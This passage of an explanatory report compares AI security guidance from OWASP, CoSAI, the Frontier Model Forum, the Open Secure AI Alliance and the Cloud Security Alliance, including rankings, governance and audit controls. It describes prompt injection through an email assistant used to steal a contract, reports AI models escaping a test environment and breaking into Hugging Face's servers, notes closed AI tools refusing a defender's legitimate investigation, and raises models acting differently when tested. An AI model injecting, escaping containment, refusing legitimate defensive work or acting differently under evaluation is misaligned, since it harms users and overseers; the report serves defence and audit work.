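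The explanation can be tested, though. Companies that run LLM applications could publish how many injection attempts they block and how many succeed. Many blocked attempts and few successes would support OWASP, while few of either would count heavily against it. Researchers could also compare success rates on well-defended and neglected routes. Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so if defences keep the numbers down, a far larger share of attempts by those routes should succeed. The easiest test would use data the project already has. People who took no part in the vote could reread a few hundred randomly chosen reports and record both the cause and the consequence of each. If prompt injection turned out to be a common cause, the low count would be a result of how the reports were labelled.

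I suspect strong defences explain some of the gap, and labelling and the choice of databases explain more. But prompt injection's first place doesn't really depend on what explains the gap. It is reasonable to rank prompt injection highly even if successful attacks are uncommon, because it gives attackers a way to trigger several of the other risks and has no complete fix.

### The opposite case: misinformation

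Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in the vote, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. According to Respan, this was the widest gap on the list, and the project's leaders asked readers to consider it carefully. Misinformation finished seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

Invicti suggests that many teams still judge this risk by how people used LLMs in the past, when the main worry was that someone would believe a chatbot's wrong answer. By 2026, model output was also triggering software tools and other agents, so an error could lead to a wrong action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours on it. The same mistake could do far more damage if the agent could change live systems.

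Some of the gap probably comes from the choice of sources. Reports of chatbots giving false advice suit a harm database, and they need no technical detail about how the failure happened. The sources that may undercount prompt injection may therefore overcount misinformation relative to the other risks. The 2026 definition of misinformation is also broad. It covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent, which could describe a large share of LLM failures.

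Some voters may also have ranked misinformation low because they think another team should deal with it, even if they believe it is common and harmful. Many security specialists regard false output as a content safety problem, and the Coalition for Secure AI excludes it from its work. Patel made a related point to ReversingLabs, saying that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm.

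I think OWASP is right to take this gap seriously, because false output has reached a public record often enough to rank highly, whatever the flaws in the method. However, OWASP treats the low count for prompt injection as misleading and the high count for misinformation as a correction to the voters. Both readings could be right, but the data needs the same scrutiny in each case. The weighting limits the effect of any mistake. In the illustrative table, equal weights would give misinformation an average of 5 and prompt injection 6.5, so misinformation would rank higher.

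### What a rank means for a particular system

A rank reflects how concerned a large group of specialists is about a risk in LLM applications in general, adjusted for one year of incidents. It isn't a probability, and it doesn't show how far apart two risks are. The second and third risks could be nearly tied, with the fourth far behind.

The right order for any one system may be quite different. Misinformation is probably the biggest problem for a museum chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, has no access to private data and can't take any actions. Excessive agency barely applies to it. For the email assistant, excessive agency could well come first, because the assistant can send mail and an attacker could use a hidden instruction to steal a contract. A company that trains its own model on text from the public has to worry about poisoning, which is fifth on the list.

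Respan recommends going through the ten entries and naming the feature of the system that makes each one possible. If no feature matches, either the risk doesn't apply or the team has overlooked part of its system. The caption on OWASP's ring diagram describes attacks as moving inwards and defences as working outwards from the centre, so a team can next take the harm it most needs to prevent and work back to the ways an attacker might cause it. The museum and the owner of the email assistant would start with different harms, whatever the ranking.

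Even when votes and incidents both support a risk's high rank, people can disagree about how to respond. The project mainly advises assuming that the model will sometimes be fooled and building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when it is. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that he agreed and would spend less on screening inputs and more on limiting what agents can reach. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, was sceptical that excessive agency should rank so high. He argued that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could make it less secure. Hayes's approach seems safer to me for systems that handle valuable data, because an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have, whereas a system that repairs itself must first detect the failure.

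Teams that cite an entry by number should include the year. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so an old test report could appear to cover a risk that nobody tested. It was hard at first to tell which edition was current, because OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 5 August 2026, two days after the date on the new edition's page, and hadn't changed a week later.

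The list also omits some of the risks that arise when a model acts on its own. OWASP now uses the LLM list for models that serve as one component of an application, and a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications for models that act with tools and memory. Many real incidents, including the one with the email assistant, could fit either list.

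## How do coalitions of companies produce guidance?

The companies that sponsor the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) choose most of the people with votes, who approve a paper once its text is finished. People who run OWASP's projects do so as individuals, and its GenAI Security Project holds the formal vote on a guide before anyone has written it. A CoSAI paper has therefore had a check of its finished text that an OWASP guide may not have had, although most of the people checking represent companies with a stake in AI.

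### Sponsors, committees and workstreams

CoSAI is an Open Project, a type of programme that OASIS Open hosts for work under open-source licences. Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), one or more sponsors can start such a project if their fees reach a minimum, they name at least one contributor and OASIS approves their charter. The project can only put forward standards within the charter's scope, which the governing board may narrow or clarify but not widen. CoSAI's exclusion of misinformation and other content safety problems from its standards is therefore close to permanent.

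CoSAI's governing board has one vote for each sponsor that takes up its seat, plus one for a representative of the technical steering committee. According to CoSAI's FAQ, the board is responsible for strategy, the budget, partnerships and final approval of official papers, while the committee oversees technical quality and direction. CoSAI (2024) offers every Premier and Founding sponsor a committee seat under governance rules that the board last revised in October 2025. The board also appoints at least two committee members from outside the sponsors, and at most one for each workstream. OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance now have seats on the committee.

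No organisation can hold two votes on CoSAI's committee. The committee must also choose its representative on the board from its non-sponsor members, so that no sponsor gets a second vote there. OWASP's GenAI project has no such limit. But CoSAI's limit only stops one company from dominating the others. If twenty sponsors took up their seats, they would hold twenty of the board's twenty-one votes, and the committee's representative would hold the other. CoSAI's GitHub page lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as the board's co-chairs, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as the committee's.

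The board decides which workstreams exist. It has added a fourth, on secure designs for AI agents, to the original three on the software supply chain, AI-assisted attacks and governance. The steering committee picks the workstream leaders and reconfirms them every year. Smaller special interest groups do narrower jobs within the workstreams. In a review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) listed groups on AI-assisted coding, telemetry (the records a running system produces) and shared responsibility for security, among others.

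### What outsiders can do

A university researcher who finds a mistake in a CoSAI draft can report it without paying or signing anything. To rewrite the passage, she must first sign a contributor licence agreement. She can then maintain one of the project's repositories, lead a workstream or take an appointed seat on the steering committee, all without a sponsor's backing. She can vote on the board only if the committee sends her there as its one representative.

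The agreement is a bigger obstacle for people who contribute on an employer's behalf, because the employer has to sign one too. If the employer refuses, OASIS must reject the contribution. An engineer at a bank, for example, may have more trouble getting approval from the legal department than from the workstream. OWASP's GenAI project doesn't require employers to sign an agreement.

### How a paper gets approved

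Anyone proposing a major change to a CoSAI draft should allow at least seven working days for comments, compared with OWASP's minimum of 72 hours. Lazy consensus applies only during drafting. Once a draft is finished, the workstream's leads get agreement among its contributors, then ask the committee and the board to review the text at the same time, over five days. The committee votes, and a paper needs a majority of all its voting members. The board then has three to five days to reach consensus, or it can hold a vote.

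A committee member who misses two meetings in a row without notice or a stand-in loses the right to vote until they attend two in a row. Without this rule, a few absent members could block a paper that nobody opposes.

OASIS also requires the board to give all contributors fourteen days' notice before it starts to decide on an official release. A paper that counts as an official release therefore takes about two and a half weeks to go from notice to approval, even if everyone likes it. That isn't long, and five days is a short time for a company's specialists to test a technical argument they haven't followed from the start.

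Most disagreements go to the group responsible for the decision, and OASIS expects that group to look for consensus before voting. Contributors shut out of a meeting or decision can appeal to the OASIS official who administers Open Projects, and can challenge that official's actions through OASIS's general appeals procedure. Those appeals concern procedure, so someone who believes a paper is technically wrong has to persuade the workstream, the committee or the board. The losing argument should stay on the record, because OASIS requires projects to hold technical discussions on public, archived tools and doesn't let anyone delete a contribution.

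### Patents and the road to a formal standard

CoSAI's contributors also promise not to assert certain patents. Without this promise, a company could persuade a workstream to recommend its patented method for checking very large files quickly, then demand royalties from everyone who followed a standard that included the recommendation. A formal standards body would have good reason to refuse a text that carried this risk.

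Contributors promise not to enforce patents against people who use what they contributed. Companies with a seat on the board extend that promise to the whole specification, including the parts other people wrote. A company that leaves the board remains bound for any draft approved more than seven days before it left, so it can't wait to see which patents a specification needs and then leave to avoid the promise. It can, however, withdraw the promise from anyone who claims that its own contribution infringes a patent.

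These promises take effect only when a text reaches a particular stage.

| Stage | What it requires | Do the patent promises apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Signed licence agreement | No, only the rights in the repository's licence |
| Release | Fourteen days' notice and board approval | No, only the rights in the licence |
| Project Specification Draft | The same, with at least two sponsors on the board | Not yet |
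| Project Specification | A check by OASIS and a Special Majority Vote of the board | Yes |
| OASIS Standard | Three statements from users, another Special Majority Vote, public review and a call for consent | Yes |
| Submission to an outside body | Board approval and compliance with OASIS's liaison policy | Yes |

According to OASIS's *Special Majority*, that vote needs at least two-thirds of the voting members in favour and no more than a quarter against. Sponsors can therefore block a specification that most of them want if more than a quarter vote against it. On a board of twenty-four, for example, a vote of seventeen to seven would fail.

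The OASIS rules allow submissions to outside bodies but do not name any. ISO is an obvious candidate for a technical standard. By settling the rights at the start, CoSAI avoids tracking down every past contributor years later. The arrangement is much less useful for an ordinary paper. For example, CoSAI's guidance on signing AI models carries a notice that it is not on the standards track and that the patent provisions of OASIS's intellectual-property policy do not apply to it.

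### From Google's plan to CoSAI's paper

The signing paper began as a task in the 2024 charter of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which planned to explore how cryptography could prove the security of AI supply chains. Several sponsors were already working on the problem elsewhere. NVIDIA helped define a signing format at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and in March 2025 it began signing every model it published in its own catalogue. The next month, Google (2025) described a plan to build on signatures "towards fully tamper-proof metadata records" and invited readers to help through CoSAI. A talk on the OpenSSF (2025) conference schedule for June covered similar material.

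In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), CoSAI mostly gave collective backing to a method that some of its sponsors had already chosen. The paper mainly recommends the OpenSSF format, which NVIDIA had been using for six months when CoSAI's board approved the paper on 29 September 2025. The subtitle, "Building towards tamper-proof ML metadata records", is close to Google's wording that April.

The paper names eighteen people, including the workstream's leads and the committee's co-chairs, and all of them list a company as their employer rather than a university, charity or public body. Of the five editors, two work for Google, one for NVIDIA and two for Thomson Reuters, an information company that is probably closer to being a customer in this market.

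The recommendation may still be right, and the editors explain why they passed over the alternatives. They found some formats too complex and others too slow for large models. Although Amazon was a founding sponsor of CoSAI, they also warned that its signing service ties users to its cloud and may cost more. An appendix lets contributors use AI for drafting if they disclose it and human experts review the result. It also suggests that editors vary the AI systems they use in order to be fair to vendors, a concern few other groups would have.

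### What a signature proves

Suppose a company runs its email assistant on a model downloaded from a public hub. The model's files hold its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. Someone who broke into the hub could replace one of those files, and the company might never notice.

To sign the model, its producer first computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if even one character of the file changes. The producer lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a secret key. After downloading the model, the company checks the signature, computes the hashes again from its own copy and compares them with the list. If they all match, the company has the files that the holder of the key signed. Hashing very large files in pieces saves time.

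Traditional signing keys last for years, so anyone who steals one can sign malicious files until somebody notices the theft. The OpenSSF format also supports short-lived certificates, which reduce this risk.

A producer can sign other statements about the model, such as which data went into it or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. CoSAI accepts this and leaves the customer to decide which producers to believe. If a producer is found to have lied about a test score, the customer can stop trusting anything else that producer has signed.

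A signature also can't show that a model is safe. If an attacker poisoned the training data before the producer signed the model, it will still pass the check. The editors recommend signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between training and publication. Signing doesn't prevent prompt injection, the email assistant's biggest weakness.

CoSAI sometimes overstates the benefits of signing models. According to its paper, signing "completely" removes the risk that a malicious hub could alter a model. But the signature is separate from the model's files, so a hub could remove it and give an altered, unsigned copy to any customer who accepts unsigned models. A hub could also supply an older version with known flaws and a valid signature. Customers therefore have to require both a signature and the right version.

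A stranger passage tells producers that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". The editors cite no law for this, and it seems very unlikely to be true. A signature could help a producer show that someone else altered a model after release, but if the model was faulty from the start, it would help an injured customer prove where the model came from. The workstream, the committee and the board all let the sentence through, which suggests that repeated approval by companies can't replace review by a sceptical outsider, such as a lawyer for the customers, who would surely have caught it.

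The paper describes three levels of maturity. A company starts by signing finished models. It then links each signature to those of the models and data it built on, and finally adds detailed statements that software can check automatically, for example to reject any model trained on unapproved data. The later levels depend on other people, since a company that adapts someone else's unsigned model can vouch only for its own changes. CoSAI has since announced a separate maturity model for AI supply chains as one of its next publications.

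### The Frontier Model Forum

CoSAI has to do its technical work in public, which makes it a poor place to discuss weaknesses that nobody has fixed. The Frontier Model Forum is better suited to those discussions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Full membership is only for companies that develop and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. A bank or hospital that only uses those models doesn't qualify, even if it knows a lot about securing them.

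In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. If one developer discovers a way around its model's safeguards, it can warn the others before criminals learn of it. The Forum also publishes short briefs for a wider audience, including one in 2024 on basic security practices for frontier developers.

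A small group of companies with similar systems can probably exchange more useful detail than a large one, because each new member could leak it. But the public sees only the general advice, without the evidence behind it. Outsiders can't easily tell how often members warn each other, or whether anyone acts on the warnings. CoSAI names the Forum in its charter as a group it hopes to work with, but the two can share only what the Forum's members are willing to make public.

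### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open security tools for software and AI agents. It began with roughly two dozen members and had more than 120 by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists more than 120 organisations as "inaugural partners", so readers can't tell from it which ones were members at the start. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all founding sponsors of CoSAI, were not members in August.

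The launch came six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NVIDIA used the incident to argue for open models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed AI tools refused its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

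This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. It doesn't settle whether releasing powerful open models makes the world safer overall, since attackers can download them too. NVIDIA acknowledges that risk but replies that closed models can also be misused. The company has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that organisations need to run their own. Its announcement also asks policymakers not to place blanket restrictions on open frontier models. The alliance is therefore a campaign as well as a technical project, which is relevant when judging its policy guidance.

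Early contributions were mostly tools. Microsoft offered PyRIT, a kit for finding risks in AI systems, and Uber offered software it uses to reconstruct what its agents did in more than 200,000 sessions a day. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, questioned how anyone would validate code from so many contributors, given that open-source projects depend largely on volunteers.

On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reported that the foundation promised neutral governance. The foundation had joined the alliance as a partner on the first day, according to its own announcement, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). A neutral host can stop NVIDIA from controlling the alliance's name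 and code, but whether votes are divided fairly among the members depends on the alliance's own rules.

Those rules were hard to find at the time of the move. The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, had a form for joining, a diagram of the parts of an AI agent that need protection and one proposal open for comment. It had no charter, list of board members or work plan. CoSAI, by contrast, had announced its first subjects at its launch.

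### Inside knowledge and outside scrutiny

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the proposal open for comment, would let organisations report AI incidents and near misses in confidence. Analysts would warn anyone affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. For an agent that reaches real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking outgoing network connections by default and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the first draft.

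SAFE rests on the best argument for letting companies lead, which is that they have information volunteers lack. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) points out that companies often investigate AI incidents privately and keep what they learn to themselves. Volunteers can't write good advice about failures they have never heard of. Companies are more likely to describe an embarrassing failure to a group they helped create, with rules on who sees the details, than to post it on a public mailing list. CoSAI instead justifies giving sponsors the votes by saying that technical participation is free because a core group of organisations pays to keep the work on track.

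However, the public may get little of this private knowledge in return. CoSAI's signing paper is a fair test because NVIDIA already had practical experience to share. The paper reports that the process was "seamless" and brought immediate security benefits. It doesn't report the cost, how many customers checked a signature or how many altered files they caught. A security manager deciding whether to pay for signing would learn that NVIDIA recommends it, but not how well it worked.

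Unequal participation can also affect who has to do the work. CoSAI advises customers to check signatures when they download a model and again just before they load it, and to write a policy on which producers to trust. The advice is technically sound, since only the customer can make the final check. But it is hard for a small company with no security team to follow, and small customers had no obvious representative among the paper's eighteen names. Although anyone may join for free, a company that pays several specialists to attend meetings will have more influence than a volunteer with one free evening a week.

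Under SAFE, reports would be confidential, but the resulting tests, detection rules and advice could be public, and no single vendor or part of the industry would control the findings. The Linux Foundation compares the scheme to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because NASA doesn't run an airline, while several of SAFE's drafters sell products that could appear in its reports. Much will therefore depend on who appoints the people who read the reports.

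It will also depend on who reports incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents just before the proposal, and they probably know more than anyone about how such failures happen. When the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September, The Stack noted that neither company had joined.

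## How does guidance become controls that an auditor can check?

A bank buying an email assistant can't learn from OWASP's Top 10 or CoSAI's papers whether the seller followed their advice. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) tries to make this checkable with a catalogue of controls, the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). For each control, CSA supplies questions for the seller to answer and steps for an auditor to follow. The seller can then post the results in a public registry.

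### What the matrix contains

The AICM is a free spreadsheet. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains in the current version. Some domains, such as identity and access management, would be familiar to any security team. Others are specific to AI, such as Model Security, which covers threats like the theft of a model's weights. Tripwire explains that each row shows whether the control concerns AI, cloud computing or both, who is responsible for it, and which system components, lifecycle stages and threat categories it applies to.

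Much of the matrix has little to do with AI. CSA built it on its older Cloud Controls Matrix, so it includes controls for data centres, human resources and staff devices. As a rough measure, Bregkou counts 97 AICM controls, about two-fifths of the total, that AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, deliberately leaves to general IT security standards. Including them is reasonable, because an attacker with physical access to a data centre can compromise an AI system without using prompt injection.

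CSA divides the work among five roles, which the email assistant can illustrate.

| Role | What it does | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes the model | The lab that trained the LLM |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying infrastructure | The company whose servers run the system |
| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies the layer between models and applications | A service that passes requests and tool commands between them |
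| Application provider | Builds the product that people use | The assistant's maker |
| AI customer | Uses the product | The bank |

A hidden instruction in an email can exploit choices made by several organizations. The AI lab decides how hard to train the model to resist such instructions, the assistant's maker decides whether the assistant can send mail without approval, and the bank using the assistant decides which mailboxes to connect. Without a written division of duties, each could assume that another had dealt with the problem.

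### What version 1.1 changed

CSA released the files for version 1.1 on 22 and 23 June 2026, but its blog post about the version is dated 14 July. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives, up from 243, and still has 18 domains. CSA also revised the wording to match its latest cloud matrix and updated the questionnaire, which now has 320 questions. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) lists Model Security, with its 13 controls, among the changes, but Bregkou notes that it was already in the first version.

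CSA did more work on the crosswalks that map the AICM to other frameworks, adding AIUC-1 and combining the mappings for two NIST documents. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, publishes AIC4, a set of criteria for AI cloud services.

| Framework | AICM controls it fully covers | Partly covers | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
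| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI RMF and AI 600-1 | 18 | 119 | 110 |

These figures show how much of the AICM each framework covers, not how much of each framework the AICM covers. A company with all 247 controls in place therefore can't conclude that it meets a fifth of the AI Act, or any other share of it. CSA's star ratings are a judgement about similarity rather than a measure of coverage. AIUC-1 gets four stars and the AI Act three, although AIUC-1 leaves more of the AICM uncovered. Bregkou justifies this by pointing out, fairly, that almost all of AIUC-1's gaps are deliberate.

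### Who writes and reviews the controls

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA)'s AI Controls Framework working group is open to anyone. Newcomers can listen to a meeting, spend fifteen minutes reviewing a nearly finished draft or help write a document from the beginning. Two CSA employees, Marina Bregkou and Daniele Catteddu, lead the group with three co-chairs from outside the organization. One co-chair works for Protect AI, which develops security products for AI, and another heads a firm that offers training and consulting on generative AI security. An earlier co-chair came from Italy's national cybersecurity agency.

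The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also posts drafts for "open peer review", in which security professionals anywhere can comment before a closing date. This differs from peer review at an academic journal, where an editor chooses qualified readers and can reject the paper. Comments on the *AICM Auditing Guidelines* closed on 3 September 2025, and CSA published the result seven weeks later in *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025).

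Seven weeks is enough time to deal with many comments, but the size of the draft is a harder problem. It had auditing steps for 243 controls and addressed five roles. If every control applied to every role, there would be 1,215 sets of steps, and few volunteers would read them all closely.

### One control, from risk to evidence

OWASP ranks excessive agency third in its 2026 list. The email assistant needs only read permission to summarise the inbox, so it has excessive agency if its maker also lets it send mail from the worker's account during that task.

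The matching AICM control, IAM-18 ("Agent Access Restriction"), limits agents to the tools and plugins they need for the task. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) advise the maker to list the agent's tools, sort them by what they can do and how sensitive the material is, and name an owner for each. The maker should then add access controls that depend on both the agent and the user making the request. For the email assistant, that could mean read-only access for summaries and a separate permission for sending.

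The next step is a questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ, made up of yes/no questions and a section where companies justify their answers and give evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) page includes the sample question "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A similar question for IAM-18 would be "Can each agent use only the tools its task requires?" (an illustration, not CSA's wording).

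Someone still has to check that a "yes" is true. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) describe what an assessor should look for under each control. The table applies the steps for IAM-18 and some related controls to the email assistant.

| What the assessor looks for | Evidence that should satisfy them |
|---|---|
| A list of the agent's roles, tools and permitted actions | A document that gives the summarising role permission to read mail only |
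| Technical limits that enforce the list | Settings, and a demonstration that the mail server refuses a request to send from that role |
| Safe handling of the agent's credentials | Records of secure storage, regular replacement and restricted access |
| Logs of the agent's actions | Entries that separate the assistant's actions from the worker's, and signs that someone reviews them |
| Confirmation of sensitive actions | A screen that shows the recipient and attachment before anything goes out |
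| Security tests that include prompt injection | A report on attempts with hidden instructions, and proof that the maker fixed the failures |

An assessor who saw all of this would have good reason to accept the "yes". But CSA spreads these checks across several controls, and its six steps for IAM-18 miss the main point of that control. They mostly cover who can configure the agent, whether one person has too much control over it and who approves emergency changes, along with credentials and logs. None of the steps includes comparing the agent's tools with its task, so an assistant that can send mail but doesn't need to could pass them all.

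Another control, AIS-11, comes closer to catching the problem. The auditor asks for the list of permitted actions and verifies that technical barriers enforce it. A maker that had written "may send mail" on the list would still pass. To catch the problem, the auditor would have to go back to the wording of IAM-18, which includes the principle of least privilege, and apply professional judgement, as CSA advises. CSA could fix this by adding a step in which the auditor asks which task needs each tool.

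AIS-15 has a different weakness. It calls for mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the developer's instructions. LLMs don't make that separation, as David C pointed out. An auditor can confirm that the developer marks where outside text begins and ends, but a buyer who sees a "yes" for AIS-15 should still assume that the model can be fooled.

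### The levels of STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has long run STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a public registry for cloud companies. STAR for AI extends it and uses the AI Controls Matrix (AICM) as the common set of controls. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* page describes the current ways to take part.

| Level and route | Who does the assessing | What the route adds |
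|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | The company itself | Published answers to the AI-CAIQ |
| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | CSA's software | An automated check of those answers |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 | An outside auditor | AI controls on top of a certificate for information security |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside auditor | AI and cloud controls on top of a certificate for AI management |
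| Level 2, attestation | An accounting firm | AI controls within a familiar type of report, such as SOC 2 |

Valid-AI-ted began as a tool for cloud companies. It uses an LLM to check the quality of self-assessments, according to Knowles (2025) in *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks*. Such software can probably spot a vague or missing answer, but it can't log in to the email assistant and check whether the assistant can send mail. On the attestation route, certified public accountants do the assessment, according to Taylor (2025) in *Preparing for STAR Attestation in AI*, a post for the audit firm Coalfire.

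ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that a company has a system for governing its AI, with set requirements and broad objectives. The AICM specifies in more detail what to put in place. The two fit together well, since only five AICM controls have no counterpart at all in the ISO standard.

The first version of Level 2, launched in November 2025, combined them loosely. The following April, Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* described the requirements as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor and a Valid-AI-ted questionnaire. If so, an outside auditor had examined the company's management system, but perhaps only the company and CSA's software had reviewed its AICM answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) called this an "initial version".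 CSA now promises that Level 2 companies on this route have had the additional controls assessed. Buyers should therefore find out when and by which route a company reached Level 2, and ask to see the auditor's report.

### What a listing establishes

A Level 1 listing shows that a company has publicly answered a standard set of questions. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *Reachly Agentic OS* (2026), a listing for software that takes orders at fast-food restaurants, mentions defences against prompt injection and full audit trails. These may work well, but a company can get a Level 1 listing without an outside audit. A Level 2 listing means that an independent assessor examined the company at a particular time. It doesn't guarantee that the product will resist a new attack, or that the answers will remain true after the maker adds a tool.

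The registry also holds other kinds of evidence, which a hurried buyer could confuse with STAR for AI certification. When CSA launched the programme, it reported that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates there. In June 2026, CSA added a designation for companies with AIUC-1 certification (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Companies that sign CSA's AI Trustworthy Pledge, which is only a voluntary promise, can also display a digital badge.

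The Cloud Security Alliance's programme page doesn't give a total number of listings. The Alliance named Microsoft and Zendesk as early holders of Level 2, and BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* reported in 2026 that Andesite was the third company in the world to reach it. BriefGlance is a news aggregator and a weak source for a worldwide count. If it was right, though, most buyers comparing AI suppliers at that point would have found none with a Level 2 listing.

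### The Catastrophic Risk Annex

On 29 April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation announced an addition to the AICM to cover much more serious failures. The alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* lists loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour as examples, and describes the possible consequences as large-scale, irreversible and society-wide. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) adds two more examples, uncontrolled escalation and systemic failures across cloud services. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that supports AI safety work, is funding the project.

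The foundation plans to identify which existing controls bear on these scenarios, write new ones where there are gaps, and define the evidence and tests an independent assessor would need. Its April timetable had four phases:

| Dates | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June–September 2026 | Turn the scenarios into auditable controls |
| October–December 2026 | Develop ways to validate them |
| January–June 2027 | Run pilot assessments and train assessors |
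| July–December 2027 | Publish registry entries, benchmarks and a report |

The plan has since become looser. In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the launch again, this time with three phases: writing the controls, having experts test them on paper, and running pilot audits. The CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page now schedules the writing for 2026 and 2027 and the pilots for 2027. The completion date is still December 2027. According to the page, a group of experts from AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is already at work, and other qualified experts can join. Neither the April nor the August announcement included finished controls.

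Auditors should be able to check for some of these risks. Security Boulevard reports that the first phase will cover limits on autonomy, control of tools and containment. An assessor can test containment by trying to reach the internet from a supposedly closed system. This test might have been useful before July, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment. Loss of human oversight is much harder to assess, because a capable model that shuts down when an assessor presses the stop button might behave differently when it isn't being tested.

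The pilot audits are the most valuable part of the plan, especially if two teams assess the same system separately and compare their conclusions. CSA is inviting organisations to express interest. The volunteers will probably be more careful than average, so good results would be weak evidence about companies that did not volunteer.

### Is certification worth having?

The best argument for certification is that it lets buyers compare suppliers. The bank can compare two suppliers' answers to the same question without writing its own questionnaire or relying on whatever each supplier chose to mention. Because the answers are public, a false one is also riskier for the supplier than a vague assurance in a sales meeting.

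It also helps that STAR is already well known in cloud security, as Tripwire points out, and that the Level 2 routes build on certificates and reports that many large companies already buy. Zendesk, for example, had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the registry before Level 2 was available. Zendesk's early success shows that the scheme is practical for a company that already holds such a certificate, but not that certified products suffer fewer attacks. A small company without those certificates would have much more to do. CSA has an interest in the scheme's growth because certification is part of its business.

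The main objection to certification is that it rewards paperwork. CSA's auditing guidelines give this some support, because many steps require the auditor to verify that a policy exists, has been approved and is reviewed every year. A company could have excellent records and poor defences. But the guidelines vary. For AIS-13, which covers running AI tools in isolated environments, auditors check the company's list of tools against other records and examine how each tool in a sample is isolated. They also read reports from people who tried to break out of the environments. They still mostly review other people's tests, so the result depends on how good those tests were.

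The paperwork has some value, because a company that can't list its agent's tools has little chance of restricting them. But a buyer of a product as powerful as the email assistant should ask for the test reports as well as the certificate.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) hasn't changed especially slowly by the standards of the field, though critics can also object that a control catalogue changes too slowly for AI. CSA released the matrix on 9 July 2025, and version 1.1 added a net four controls nearly a year later. OWASP took more than twenty months to replace the second edition of its Top 10. Auditors had to wait until October 2025 for CSA's first auditing guidelines, but CSA published the guidelines for version 1.1 within a day of the questionnaire.

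Listings can lag further behind. Reachly's April 2026 listing uses version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, and a company that has just paid for an audit has little reason to repeat it whenever CSA publishes an update. Frequent changes to the controls would make this worse, because buyers would be comparing answers to different questions. The auditing steps are easier to change. The rule that an agent should have only the tools it needs will probably make sense for years, while the ways to check it will change with each new kind of agent. CSA could revise those steps several times a year without changing the controls.

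## What do the groups advise for AI agents, and do their documents agree?

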